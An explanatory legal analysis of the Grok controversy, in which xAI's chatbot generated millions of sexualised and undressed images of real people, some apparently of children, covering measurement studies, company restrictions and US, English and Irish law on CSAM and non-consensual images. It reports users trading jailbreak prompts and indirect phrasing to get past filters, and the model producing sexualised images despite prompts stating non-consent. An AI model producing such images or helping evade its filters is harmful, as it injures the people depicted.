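# Applying existing criminal and product-safety law to AI developers whose models produce illegal images: the Grok case

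## What did Grok generate, and how did its developer respond?

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It generates text and images, and people can use it on its own website and app or on X (formerly Twitter). In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began telling it to undress people, mostly women, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Within two weeks it had generated millions of sexualised images, some of which appeared to show children.

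Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), and New Mexico followed on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). All three states rely on consumer-protection law, but other laws might also apply. Most countries have long had offences covering child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that sexually depict a person under 18. Many also forbid non-consensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. Laws on defective products and personal data might apply too. Legislators wrote most of these laws before image generators existed, and it is unclear whether they cover a company whose software makes the picture at somebody else's request.

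### One model, three ways in

An image model is a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures and captions. To edit a photograph, it converts the photograph and a written instruction into numbers, then computes a new picture that fits both. The parts that the instruction doesn't affect, usually the face and the background, stay roughly the same, and the model fills in the rest with whatever its training makes likely. So a model that "removes" a dress generates a body and joins it to a real face, rather than revealing the person's actual body. The company that runs the model can add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a check on the finished picture before anyone sees it.

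Users could reach Grok's image tools by three routes, and the company later restricted them at different times and to different degrees.

The most visible way to generate images was through the @Grok account on X. A user replied to a post, tagged the account and wrote an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and the account posted the edited picture in the same thread. The target received each picture as a notification, and DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, count each one as a new instance of harassment. People mostly did this to others. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok. Of these, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to someone else's post.

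X also let users edit pictures in its feed with an "Edit image" button or, in the app, by pressing and holding an image. These edits stay out of the public feed, according to Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, so outsiders cannot count them.

The remaining way to generate images was through Grok's own website and app, which are separate from X and let users work in private and choose whether to share the results. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), these services had included a "spicy mode" for adult content, with full nudity, since August 2025, and they produced much more explicit material than the public account did.

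For legal purposes, it helps to distinguish the user, the developer and the platform. The user types the instruction, the developer (xAI) trains the model and decides what it will refuse, and the platform (X) is the service on which people share content. Developers and platforms are often unrelated businesses, but xAI bought X in March 2025, so the two have belonged to one group throughout the controversy. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, then SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October. The company was still called xAI when the controversial images appeared.

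### The surge of December and January

Grok became able to edit uploaded photographs in March 2025. By May, there were reports of users getting it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. AI Forensics says such requests escalated throughout December.

According to the same organisation's timeline, the @Grok account posted an "apology" on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls aged between about 12 and 16. The chatbot generated this text, so it is weak evidence of what anybody at xAI knew that day.

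Virginia alleges in its suit that X rolled out image generation and editing to all users in December, and a report carried by the news aggregator Newswav dates the new editing feature to 29 December. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted 311,762 images from the @Grok account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise. Musk's picture probably caused part of the rise, but the editing feature was only two days old when he shared it, so the counts can't show how much each contributed.

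The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the case of a 23-year-old student who had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing. When she reported a different post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

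### Counting the images

Four groups tried to measure the output while it was happening or shortly afterwards. They all looked only at the @Grok account's public posts, so their figures don't cover the button, the website or the app.

Bouchaud's study, the earliest, gathered about 20,000 images that the account had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of some 8,500 users, without selecting for content. It used Gemini, a Google vision model, to classify each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent sex and age, and how much clothing they wore. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Gemini put the apparent age at 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found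 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young.

These last figures have been repeated inaccurately. The 2% covers every young-looking person, however dressed, and "18 or younger" includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. AI Forensics' own later policy brief restates the result as "under 18", though a footnote adds that the people were not necessarily in minimal attire. The relevant figure for sexualised images of minors is the 30, or 0.15% of the sample.

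Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. She counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour and classed 85% of all Grok's images as sexualised. The Star gives an average of 79 undressing images an hour for the five other leading websites of this kind. Many retellings give a ratio of about 85 to 1 against the five sites combined, but the wording doesn't make clear whether 79 is the total or the average per site. If it is the average per site, the combined ratio is nearer 17 to 1. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Grok's includes sexually suggestive images and the other counts undressing images.

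Oh's hourly figure may also be too low. If 6,700 images were 85% of the output, the account was posting about 7,900 an hour, while the New York Times count averages roughly 20,000 an hour over nine days. Either the account posted unusually few images on 5 January, or Oh's collection missed a large part of the total. The first explanation seems unlikely, because X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January.

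Conger and colleagues made their own estimate by running 525,000 of the images posted from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checking a selection by eye. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The figures that politicians and newspapers repeat most come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the center took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with AI assistance. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of which were likely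 to show children. Extrapolated to all the images Grok posted in those 11 days, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 likely to show children.

The second estimate rests on a small count. 23,000 out of 4.6 million is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 20,000 is 100, so each image that the Center found stands for about 230. Chance alone would shift such a count from one sample to the next. For rare items in a random sample, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the count, here about 10. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard deviations each way:

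101 ± 2 × √101 ≈ 101 ± 20 images in the sample

That is an error of about 20% either way, which puts the total between 19,000 and 28,000. The square-root shortcut does not suit the 12,995 sexualised images because they make up most of the sample. For them, the full binomial formula gives an error of 2 × √(20,000 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 135 images either way, or about 1%.

Classification errors add to the uncertainty, and they affect the smaller count most. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one adult image in 400 as a sexualised child. In a sample of 20,000, that would produce about 50 false hits, half of the reported count, unless a person checked each one and removed the errors. Missed images of children would make the count too low. Bouchaud found 30 images in a sample of the same size, against the Center's 101. The difference gives some idea of how much method and timing can change the result,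 although most of Bouchaud's period fell before the surge and the two categories differ. The reported figure also counts images, and one photograph can be the source of many. Several of Bouchaud's worst examples came from a single original post.

Even at the low end of the range, the account was posting about 70 sexualised images an hour of people who looked like children.

### "Sexualised" is not a legal category

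The four groups put the sexualised or scantily dressed share at 41%, 53%, 65% and 85%. The dates differ a little, but most of the spread probably comes from what each group counted. The Center classed an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with fluid on the body that was meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify, as would a picture an adult had made of herself for fun or one of a person who does not exist. The definition does not include consent, so it does not distinguish non-consensual intimate images from ordinary pictures.

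The phrase "appears to be a child" raises a similar problem, because a vision model guesses age from a face. If the picture is an edit of a real photograph, investigators can identify the person and establish a date of birth, which may show that the person is older or younger than the model guessed. An invented person has no date of birth, and countries differ on whether the law then goes by appearance. A sexualised image of a real child is also not always CSAM. DiResta and Szóka, writing about American law, think that Grok's near-nude pictures of a 14-year-old actress likely fall outside the legal definition, which requires more than revealing clothes. Bouchaud explicitly declines to make any legal assessment.

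The images closest to the core of the criminal law seem to have come from Grok's website and app, where the evidence is thinnest. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* explains that some of what users created there appeared in Google's search results, and researchers worked from what they could find that way. AI Forensics judged almost 10% of a batch of about 800 items to show photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. It later examined some 2,000 user conversations with Grok, found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority, and passed on those with suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that handles reports of CSAM. These findings establish that the tool could produce such material and that people used it to do so, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the items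 a search engine indexes are not a random sample.

### The company's restrictions

In his first substantive response, on 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The tool itself did not change for most of another week.

On 9 January (8 January in the New York Times account), the @Grok account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The standalone app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). So did the "Edit image" button on X, as Tech Brew (2026) noted the same day. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, had accounted for 22% of the public account's image generations before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Critics said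 that X had put a price on the abuse instead of stopping it. That is a fair description of the policy, but the limit also cut off the users who had been making nearly four fifths of the account's images.

X announced a broader block on 14 January. According to the German broadcaster DW, X's safety team said it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. X also blocked users from generating such images if they were in places where the images are illegal. The technology site Gizmodo pointed out that different rules applied to people who tagged the account and people who opened the Grok tab inside X. On the same day, Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors from Grok and blamed "adversarial hacking".

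On the public account, the share of images in AI Forensics' samples that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall reduces the number of images but does not obviously change what they show, so X had probably put some filtering in place, at least partly before the announcement. A group of state attorneys general who wrote to xAI that month accepted that its measures "appear to have reduced the volume", in the words of the Washington State Attorney General, but asked for proof that the reduction would last.

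Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's account now produced few bikini pictures but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine of its journalists then tested the chatbot and obtained sexualised images even after writing in the prompt that the person had not consented, or was vulnerable and would be humiliated. An explicit statement that the person has not consented is about as clear a warning as a system could receive. By 19 March the company had limited image generation to paying subscribers on the app and website as well.

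In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic adds that SpaceX had estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its IPO filings. But researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, and forum users were complaining about the tighter moderation. Those who still got explicit results often did so by describing what they wanted indirectly, without explicit words.

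The autumn lawsuits add allegations that no court has yet tested. Virginia says that the companies misled the public in January about how much they had restricted, and that they were slow to act when users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get a model past its safeguards. New Mexico alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and minors from that state, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings.

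SpaceXSI replied in November that it had acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports such people to the police. This explanation partly fits the later period, since by June users did have to phrase their requests to slip past a filter. It does not fit the turn of the year, when users needed no workaround. AI Forensics found that they asked publicly in plain words and Grok's account posted the picture.

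## When is an AI-generated sexual image illegal?

Whether a sexual image is illegal depends on whom it shows, how explicit it is and, for an adult, whether that person agreed to it. The table compares US federal law with the law of England and Wales for four kinds of AI-generated image. Scotland, Northern Ireland and the American states have their own statutes.

| Picture | United States (federal law) | England and Wales |
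|---|---|---|
| A real child's photograph, altered | Illegal if it appears to show "sexually explicit conduct", which can include some clothed images | Illegal if "indecent", even with no sexual activity |
| A realistic child who does not exist | Illegal to make, send or receive if obscene; one appeals court protects keeping it at home | Illegal if indecent, even to possess |
| A real adult made to appear nude without consent | Illegal to publish in most cases, but not to create | Illegal to share, create or request |
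| A real adult put in a bikini without consent | Usually legal | Probably legal, though underwear can make it illegal |

### An altered photograph of a real child

US federal law still uses the term "child pornography" for CSAM. Under section 2256(8), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, a picture of sexually explicit conduct qualifies in any of three circumstances, which lawyers refer to by letter:

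- (A) Making the picture involved a minor engaging in the conduct.
- (B) The picture is a digital image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor engaging in the conduct.
- (C) Somebody created, adapted or modified the picture so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

Limb (C) covers an edit of a real child's photograph. A person is an identifiable minor if viewers could recognise them as a real individual, by their face or another feature, and they were under 18 either at the time of the edit or in the original photograph. An adult woman can qualify if somebody edits her old school photograph. Prosecutors don't have to prove the person's identity.

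All three limbs require sexually explicit conduct, which for limb (C) means one of a short list of sexual acts or the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A picture of a child in revealing clothes shows no sexual act, so its legality turns on the word "lascivious", which Congress did not define. Many courts use six factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal trial court in California:

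1. whether the focal point of the picture is the child's genitals or pubic area;
2. whether the setting is sexually suggestive;
3. whether the child is in an unnatural pose, or in clothes inappropriate for their age;
4. whether the child is clothed, partly clothed or nude;
5. whether the picture suggests coyness or a willingness to engage in sexual activity;
6. whether the maker intended it to arouse the viewer.

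A picture does not have to meet all six, and nudity is only one of them. A note to section 2252 of the U.S. Code records that Congress intended "exhibition" to include some images of clothed children. The technology think tank ITIF therefore argues in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* that Grok's sexualised images of children could be CSAM even if none of the children were nude.

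DiResta and Szóka, by contrast, thought that the near-nude pictures of a 14-year-old actress were probably not CSAM. The two views are compatible because the answer depends largely on what the user asked for. If Grok only swaps a child's clothes for a bikini, the original pose and framing remain. The third factor and perhaps the sixth may then count against the picture, but the first probably does not. A request for a different pose or a closer view could change the result.

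The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the Dost factors in *United States v. Charles Hillie* (2022). It instead asks whether the minor displays the relevant part of the body in a way that connotes sexual desire, or an inclination towards sexual activity, by someone or something in the picture. This test focuses on what the picture depicts rather than the maker's motives, so a simple change of clothes would be harder to prosecute there.

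English law sets a lower threshold. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, show or distribute an "indecent" photograph of a child, and a 1988 statute covers possession. In 1994 Parliament extended both laws to pseudo-photographs, meaning any image, made by computer graphics or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. A convincing AI edit meets that definition. Crude composites fall outside it. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that two photographs taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because nobody would take the result for a single photograph.

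Parliament did not define "indecent", and juries apply what judges call recognised standards of propriety. In two 1988 cases, the Court of Appeal held that jurors may consider the child's age (*R v Owen*) but not the photographer's motive (*R v Graham-Kerr*). The rule on motive is the reverse of the sixth Dost factor. An image can be indecent without showing sexual activity, and the lowest of the three sentencing categories covers such images. An edited photograph could therefore be legal under American federal law and illegal in England, although a jury is unlikely to find ordinary swimwear indecent in itself.

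### A child who does not exist

Banning sexual images of invented children raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of a recent appeals ruling, recounts how the problem arose. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM because producing it involves abusing a child and circulating it adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let them ban possession at home too.

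In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including images made without a child. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that its earlier decisions on child pornography rested on protecting the children in the pictures, and that an image made without a child has no such victim.

The Court rejected all of the government's other arguments. The government's lawyers said abusers could use invented images to groom children, but the Court held that Congress may not ban material fit for adults just because a child might see it. They said such images encourage abuse, but the Court found the link too remote. They argued that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, which the Court thought implausible because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if an invented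 picture would do. They also said prosecutors would struggle to prove which pictures showed real children, but the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech.

The ruling left limb (C) in force. Nobody had challenged it, and the justices observed that altered photographs of real children affect those children's interests. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld limb (C).

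In 2003, Congress responded to the decision by rewriting limb (B) to cover only images that an ordinary viewer would think show a real child, which excludes drawings and cartoons. Prosecutors do not have to prove at the outset that the child is real. But under section 2252A, a defendant can still avoid conviction under limb (B) by showing that no actual minor was involved in making the picture, so the limb does not reliably make images of invented children illegal.

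For those cases Congress created a separate offence, section 1466A, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers pictures of any kind, including cartoons, and prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. They do have to show that the picture is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it:

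- appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthily sexual) interest by the standards of the local community;
- depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and
- lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Section 1466A also has an alternative version for the most explicit images, under which prosecutors need to prove only that the image lacks serious value. That version looks more vulnerable to a challenge based on *Ashcroft* because it leaves out the other two parts of the Miller test.

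The offence covers producing, distributing, receiving or simply possessing such images. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image model Stable Diffusion on a laptop, added components so it could depict genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram account had sent such images to a minor, and police traced the account to Anderegg. The government concedes that the pictures do not show a real child. It brought four charges under section 1466A: production, distribution, transfer to a minor under 16, and possession.

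The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The other three charges stand. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for the court that the result followed from two Supreme Court precedents, *Ashcroft* and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). *Stanley* gives people a right to keep obscene material privately at home.

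*Osborne* had made an exception to that right for images of real children, and the government asked the Seventh Circuit to extend it to invented ones. According to Law.co's copy of the ruling, the judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons in *Ashcroft* in 2002. *Ashcroft* left room for the government to prove a much stronger link between invented images and real abuse, but the government's lawyers had offered no new evidence. The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A future prosecutor with better evidence might therefore get a different result.

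The decision would do little to help someone who makes such pictures with Grok. The court ruled only on possession at home, and a Grok user also produces the picture, or at least receives it over the internet. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. Both rulings can stand, but the result is odd, because a person may have a right to keep a picture at home that it was a crime to obtain.

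The Supreme Court's 2002 answer about proof has held up less well than its other answers, because image models can now make pictures that investigators can't tell from photographs, as two of the justices predicted. Judge Lee, in a separate opinion that a second judge joined, asked the Supreme Court for more guidance in a suitable case. Calvert (2026) made the same request in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*.

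England avoids this problem because its pseudo-photograph rule goes by appearance. If an image gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the courts treat it as showing a child, even if some physical features are an adult's. The rule applies even if no real child exists, and it has no exception for images kept at home. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, states in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that possessing intimate or sexual images of under-18s is illegal "whether they have been created artificially or not".

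Cartoons and obviously computer-made pictures don't look like photographs, so they fall outside the 1978 Act. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, which covers them. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. It must also either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. This threshold is well above indecency, so the same scene could be illegal as a realistic image and legal as a drawing. The maximum sentence is three years.

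Ireland uses a single definition for both. Its Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 covers any visual representation of a person who is, or is depicted as, a child, and "person" includes a computer-generated figure. But the picture must either show explicit sexual activity or have as its main feature the depiction of the genital or anal region for a sexual purpose. Irish law therefore covers more kinds of image than the English rule on photographs, but sets a stricter test for what they must show.

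### An adult made to appear nude

Sexual pictures of adults are generally legal in both countries, so the offences depend on consent. The main federal statute is the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people online, with separate offences for authentic images and for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with software, including AI, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. Where the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery and that:

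- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image depicts a minor. For images of minors, instead of those four conditions, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody. Congress excluded images that already count as child pornography or fall under section 1466A, so the offence involving minors mainly extends the law to nude images that are not lascivious or obscene.

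The conditions for adults probably exist partly because of the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out in *Did Grok break the law?* that the Constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, whether or not AI made it.

The words "could not distinguish" may cause difficulty in the Grok case. In the Harvard Gazette article *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*, First Amendment scholar Rebecca Tushnet says that American law handles deception much better than it handles pictures that viewers know are manipulated. The @Grok account posted its edits directly beneath the requests for them, so anyone reading the thread knew they were fake. A defendant could argue that no reasonable person would mistake such a picture for a real one. Prosecutors would reply that the picture itself must be compared with an authentic one, regardless of the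 surrounding posts. The prosecutors' reading seems better, since a forger could otherwise avoid the law by adding a label, but the phrase "viewed as a whole" in the definition leaves some room for dispute.

A larger gap is that the Act covers publishing or threatening to publish an image, but not creating one. A user who made a nude picture of a colleague in Grok's private app and showed it to no one would not commit either offence.

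English law now covers that user. Ofcom explains that it was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to, and that since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create or request one. Parliament passed the new offences, which concern images of adults, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had, but need not prove harm or an intention to cause it. The requesting offence applies even if nobody makes the image.

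Courts may have to decide whether typing an instruction to a chatbot counts as creating an image or requesting one, but the two offences together appear to cover any user who obtains a picture this way. The new offences do not apply retrospectively, and the surge on X came a month before they took effect, so prosecutors have to rely on the older sharing offence for those pictures.

### The 48-hour removal duty

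The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires online platforms to remove intimate images when the person shown, or a representative, asks. The request must be signed, identify the picture, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The limit to identical copies matters more with image generators, because a user can produce a slightly different picture in seconds that the duty would not cover.

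Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the duty did not apply during the Grok surge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing it on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, and opened a website for complaints. The week before, it had written to at least 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May, according to Orrick, it sent warning letters to 12 more companies. The FTC described them as providers of "nudify" tools, which turn a clothed photograph into a nude one, and said they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. By sending these warnings, the agency indicated that it regards at least some image generators as platforms with a duty to remove pictures.

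In September the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people under the Act. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

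### An adult in a bikini

Bikini and underwear pictures of adults made up a large part of what Grok's public account posted, and criminal law covers them least. The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. Unless an image shows sexual activity or bodily fluids, that definition requires uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered adult female nipple. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says in CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire* that an image of a person in a bikini may therefore fall outside the Act.

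The Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image, so a fake is covered only if it shows as much of the body as an authentic picture would have to. CyberScoop therefore seems to be mistaken in suggesting that victims could use the section on digital forgeries instead. The removal duty has the same limit.

The English definition is wider. Under section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, an image is intimate if it shows all or part of a person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and a body part covered only by underwear or transparent clothing counts as exposed. There is an exception for anything of a kind that people ordinarily see in public, which probably covers swimwear but not lingerie. Since February, somebody in England who has a chatbot create an image of a colleague in lingerie may well be committing an offence, while asking for a bikini instead is probably legal.

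The images that strangers on X made from the 23-year-old student's photograph illustrate where the line might fall. The first, which showed her in a bikini, would probably be legal in both England and the United States. The second, which replaced the bikini with dental floss, would probably count as intimate in England, since people do not ordinarily dress like that in public. In the United States, it would depend on which parts of her body the floss covered.

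For pictures that are not explicit enough, ITIF recommends enforcing the laws on harassment and cyberstalking. Those laws work better against one person who acts repeatedly than against many people who each act once. The federal cyberstalking offence requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose, and English harassment law has a similar requirement. The student's two pictures came from two different people, and if each made only one request, neither would have met that requirement.

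## Can the developer be guilty of a crime, or only the user?

Musk's companies ran the system that generated both of the pictures strangers made of the student. They maintain that the people who type the requests are the offenders. In the November statement that Rankin quotes, SpaceXSI called attempts to create such material a serious crime and said that "the individuals who do it" should be prosecuted.

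Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental element, such as knowledge, intent or recklessness. Someone can be guilty of committing the crime directly or of helping another person commit it. To convict a company, prosecutors must also show that a person's actions and knowledge count as the company's own. A case against xAI could fail on any of these points.

### Who makes the picture?

US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly produces an altered sexual image of an identifiable child with intent to distribute it, or who knowingly distributes one. Crimes in England include making, showing and distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child. Legislators wrote these laws with a person at a camera or computer in mind, and no court in either country seems to have decided how they apply to a company whose servers generate an image automatically.

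Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, thinks both the user and xAI can be liable. "The company is creating this new material", he says in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*, so the result is not simply the user's content. The way the system works supports this view, because the user supplies a photograph and a few words, and xAI's model generates the rest.

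The opposing view is that the user makes the picture and the model is a tool, like a camera. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) reaches roughly this conclusion for German law. For the study, Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and legal scholars analysed the same invented scenarios separately and then settled their differences. They concluded that the user is normally the main offender, because the user starts the generation, and that the person responsible for the model is at most an accomplice unless further conditions apply.

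American copyright law offers the tool view some support. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that when a cable company's customers recorded programmes on its remote servers, the customers made the copies, since they pressed the button. But the company's system copied programmes that already existed, whereas Grok generates a body that the user never drew. The camera comparison works better for a model that somebody downloads and runs at home, as Anderegg allegedly did with Stable Diffusion, because the developer then has no part in generating the individual picture.

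English courts may be able to accept both views. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a man who downloaded indecent images had "made" them, because to make something is to cause it to exist. By that reasoning, the user who types the request and the company whose servers carry it out could both have "made" the image.

Distribution is easier to attribute to the company because its own @Grok account published each picture. Even in the private app, the company gives the picture to the user, and under English and Irish law, passing an image to one other person is enough for distribution. The German team also thinks that a provider's legal position is worse if it shares the results directly than if it leaves users to pass on links.

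The company could argue that the chatbot posted the images. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes a similar argument by Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares. The airline said the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. That was a civil negligence case, but a criminal court seems unlikely to accept the argument either.

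English law has one exemption that might help X. When somebody shares an intimate image of an adult through an internet service, the provider of that service does not count as sharing it for the purposes of the sharing offence. The exemption plainly covers a platform whose users post pictures, but it is less clear that it covers a provider whose own account posts them.

A civil court may be the first to rule on these questions. In March, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action against xAI in California for three people who allege that users turned their childhood photographs into CSAM with Grok. One claim relies on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-pornography crimes sue whoever committed them. The judge may therefore have to decide whether xAI "produced" or "distributed" the pictures within the meaning of the criminal statute, although the plaintiffs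 need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities.

### What "knowingly" requires

Under American law, as Just Security summarizes it, a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know that the law forbids it. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to be guilty, a distributor of child pornography must know that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. English law is similar. In *R v Smith* and *R v Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the act of making an indecent image must be deliberate, and that the person must know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child.

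Grok's automation makes knowledge difficult to prove. The system answers within seconds, so no employee reviews each picture before the user receives it. People at xAI may have known that some of Grok's pictures sexualised children without knowing this about any particular picture when Grok generated it. John Langford, who teaches at Yale Law School, said in *Grok is undressing children* (Field, 2026) that the knowledge requirement raises "really hard questions". Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University called the companies' liability "uncharted territory".

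Prosecutors could try to answer with arithmetic. A common definition of knowledge in American criminal law includes awareness that a result is practically certain. If a fraction *p* of all pictures is illegal, and each picture is independent of the others, the chance that *n* pictures include at least one illegal picture is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample suggests that about 0.5% of the pictures Grok posted were sexualised images of likely children. Suppose that only one in a hundred of those met the federal definition of child pornography, or 1 in 20,000 of all the pictures posted. At 20,000 pictures an hour, the account would post 100,000 in five hours, and the chance that at least one was illegal would be about 99.3%. Anyone at the company who knew the rate would have been practically certain that the account would post an illegal picture that day.

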